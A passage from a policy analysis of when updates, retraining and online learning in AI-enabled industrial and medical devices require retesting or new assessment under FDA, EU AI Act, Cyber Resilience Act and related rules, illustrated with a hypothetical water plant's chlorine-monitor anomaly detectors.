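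The FDA's nonbinding guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, evaluating and releasing each new version, with pass marks set in advance. The third assesses benefits and risks, including the combined effect of several changes. If a new version fails the protocol's tests, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan.

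The statute also limits the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues found in simulations of approval rules. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by comparing it with one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before the planned changes, so that small losses do not carry over from one product to the next.

A plant supplier could write a similar plan for the detector on the second chlorine monitor. The plan might keep the detector's present settings and let its centre move only between 0.9 and 1.1 milligrams per litre, as in the retest plan. The testers' finding that the detector rejects a reading of 1.8 would then hold for every state the supplier's plan allows. Any change to the settings or limits would need new approval.

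If the plan in the documentation were as vague as "adapts to seasonal conditions", the supplier could argue that it covered a centre of 1.6, which an attacker could reach with 300 false readings. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes depends on what the provider determined in advance, not on who caused the change. The supplier would still have to meet the Act's requirement to resist poisoning, but the shift might not trigger a new assessment that would reveal a failure to do so.

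Two differences limit the comparison with medicine. First, the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas a provider of AI for the water supply can assess its own plan. Second, a medical protocol mostly measures how well a device performs on patients' data. A plant's protocol would also need attack tests, because retraining can make a model more accurate on ordinary data but easier to attack, as Angioni and colleagues found with image classifiers.

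### Three events at the invented plant

Suppose the plant is in the EU, all its products went on sale after the new rules took effect, and the anomaly detectors count as high-risk. The PLC's manufacturer issues new firmware, the supplier retrains the main detector every January, and the second monitor's detector learns from each hourly reading. The table shows whether each event requires a test or a new assessment.

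| Rules and their force | Firmware update | Scheduled retraining | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's controls: binding on US federal agencies | Analyse the change, and test it first on moderate- and high-impact systems | As for firmware | Unclear for each update |
| IEC 62443: binding by contract or where a law adopts it | The developer checks security updates | Depends on the risk assessment | Depends on the risk assessment |
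| CISA's guidance: voluntary | Not specific to ordinary firmware | Validate in simulation before deployment | Monitor for drift and return to conventional control at set thresholds |
| Cyber Resilience Act: binding on manufacturers | No new assessment for a pure security fix, but possibly for a new feature | New assessment if it affects cybersecurity compliance or the intended purpose | Unclear |
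| AI Act: binding on providers of high-risk systems | Usually none for a conventional PLC | None if planned in the first assessment, otherwise a judgement | None within documented limits, otherwise a judgement |

Under the European rules, a manufacturer needs no new assessment for firmware that only closes a password flaw, though it must still test its products regularly. If the same release adds a web page for remote maintenance, the manufacturer must consider whether the page raises the cybersecurity risk. It very likely does, because it gives attackers a new way in.

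New firmware for the second chlorine monitor could make it send a reading every six minutes instead of every hour. Its detector would then learn ten times as fast in clock time, although nobody had changed the detector. Schnurr describes a similar case in a hospital, where one supplier recalibrates a program that scores patients' risk, and a second supplier's warning system becomes less reliable because it uses those scores. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification by itself, and it is unclear how the law should treat the combination. The plant's owner is best placed to notice such an effect, since each supplier knows only its own product.

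Whether a retrained system needs a new assessment is clear only if the supplier planned for the retraining. For example, the supplier's documentation might allow a new version each January, trained on the previous twelve months of readings from the same sensors, if it still detects at least 90 per cent of a fixed set of attacks. A version that meets these conditions needs no new assessment. Without such a plan, the supplier has to decide whether retraining has affected compliance, which it can hardly know without testing the new version. The legal duty to reassess may therefore depend on the result of a test.

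Schnurr does not settle a comparable case, in which a company retrains a recruitment program on the latest year of job applications and the program's accuracy shifts slightly between groups of applicants. The equivalent at the plant would be a detector that performs as well as before on average but misses more attacks in summer.

For online learning, the documented limits matter more than the number of updates. The detector can make 8,760 updates a year without a new assessment if its centre stays within the range the supplier set and assessed. If the centre leaves that range, the exemption no longer applies, but a new assessment is compulsory only if the change also affects compliance or purpose. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition does not distinguish between changes a person installs and changes a product makes to itself, but its recitals on software discuss updates. A court could reasonably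 decide either way on whether the definition covers changes a product makes to itself.

The owner may also take on the supplier's duties, because under the AI Act anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If a plant engineer rewrites the detector's program so that its learning step rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the waterworks might have to do the new assessment itself. If the engineer instead makes the change on a settings screen that the supplier provides, the owner's duty is less clear and probably depends on whether the supplier assessed that setting.

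### Whether retesting should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory retesting is that the people who would pay for a test are not the ones most exposed to the danger. In a water system, for example, the owner and suppliers decide whether to look for ways of contaminating the water that customers drink. ISAGCA's guest author, a former consultant at Schneider Electric, reports that many plant owners avoid penetration tests for fear of disruption and rely on risk assessment alone. Regulation sometimes makes owners test, the author adds, but with limited scope and budget. The post gives no figures, but its account fits the hazards measured in the Lancaster experiments.

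Compulsory tests can also do harm by delaying security fixes. Suppose a plant's suppliers issued four security fixes a year, and the law required a full six-week test before the plant could install each one. The plant would spend 24 weeks a year with flaws that its suppliers had already fixed, while attackers could study the fixes to find those flaws. If the test covered only the affected parts and took three days, the total delay would be 12 days. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids much of this problem by exempting pure security fixes from reassessment and requiring manufacturers to issue them separately from new features where technically feasible.

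Similarly, if every retraining of a learned component required an expensive assessment, a supplier might keep using an old model that no longer matched the plant. A rule requiring a full test after every change would in effect ban the tuning program, which changes the gains every hour. The European Union has acknowledged that complying with the AI Act was a heavier burden than expected, though it blamed late standards and late preparations by national authorities, not retesting.

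There is little evidence on either side because the main European duties have not yet taken effect. Schnurr favours clearer criteria and lists of examples over a fixed rule for every update. Apple and Microsoft, which both have an interest in light duties, are members of the research centre that published Schnurr's paper, but predictable criteria would also help owners.

The case for mandatory retesting is strongest when a change gives a component new access, new authority over the process or wider limits on its learning. Such changes are infrequent and easy to identify, and they can make earlier results worthless. Security fixes should be installed after a short bench check, with any fuller test following by a fixed date. For models that keep learning in operation, a regulator would do better to require tested limits than repeated tests of the model's current state. Someone other than the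 supplier should review those limits, because a supplier has a reason to set them wide.

Owners can set their own requirements by contract without waiting for legislation. The Cyber Resilience Act allows buyers to set stricter security requirements than its own, and CISA advises owners to negotiate contracts that make suppliers disclose AI features and let operators switch them off. The invented plant's owner could require each supplier to announce model changes 30 days ahead, provide a copy for the test bench and state numerical limits on learning. Urgent security fixes would need an exception to the 30-day notice.
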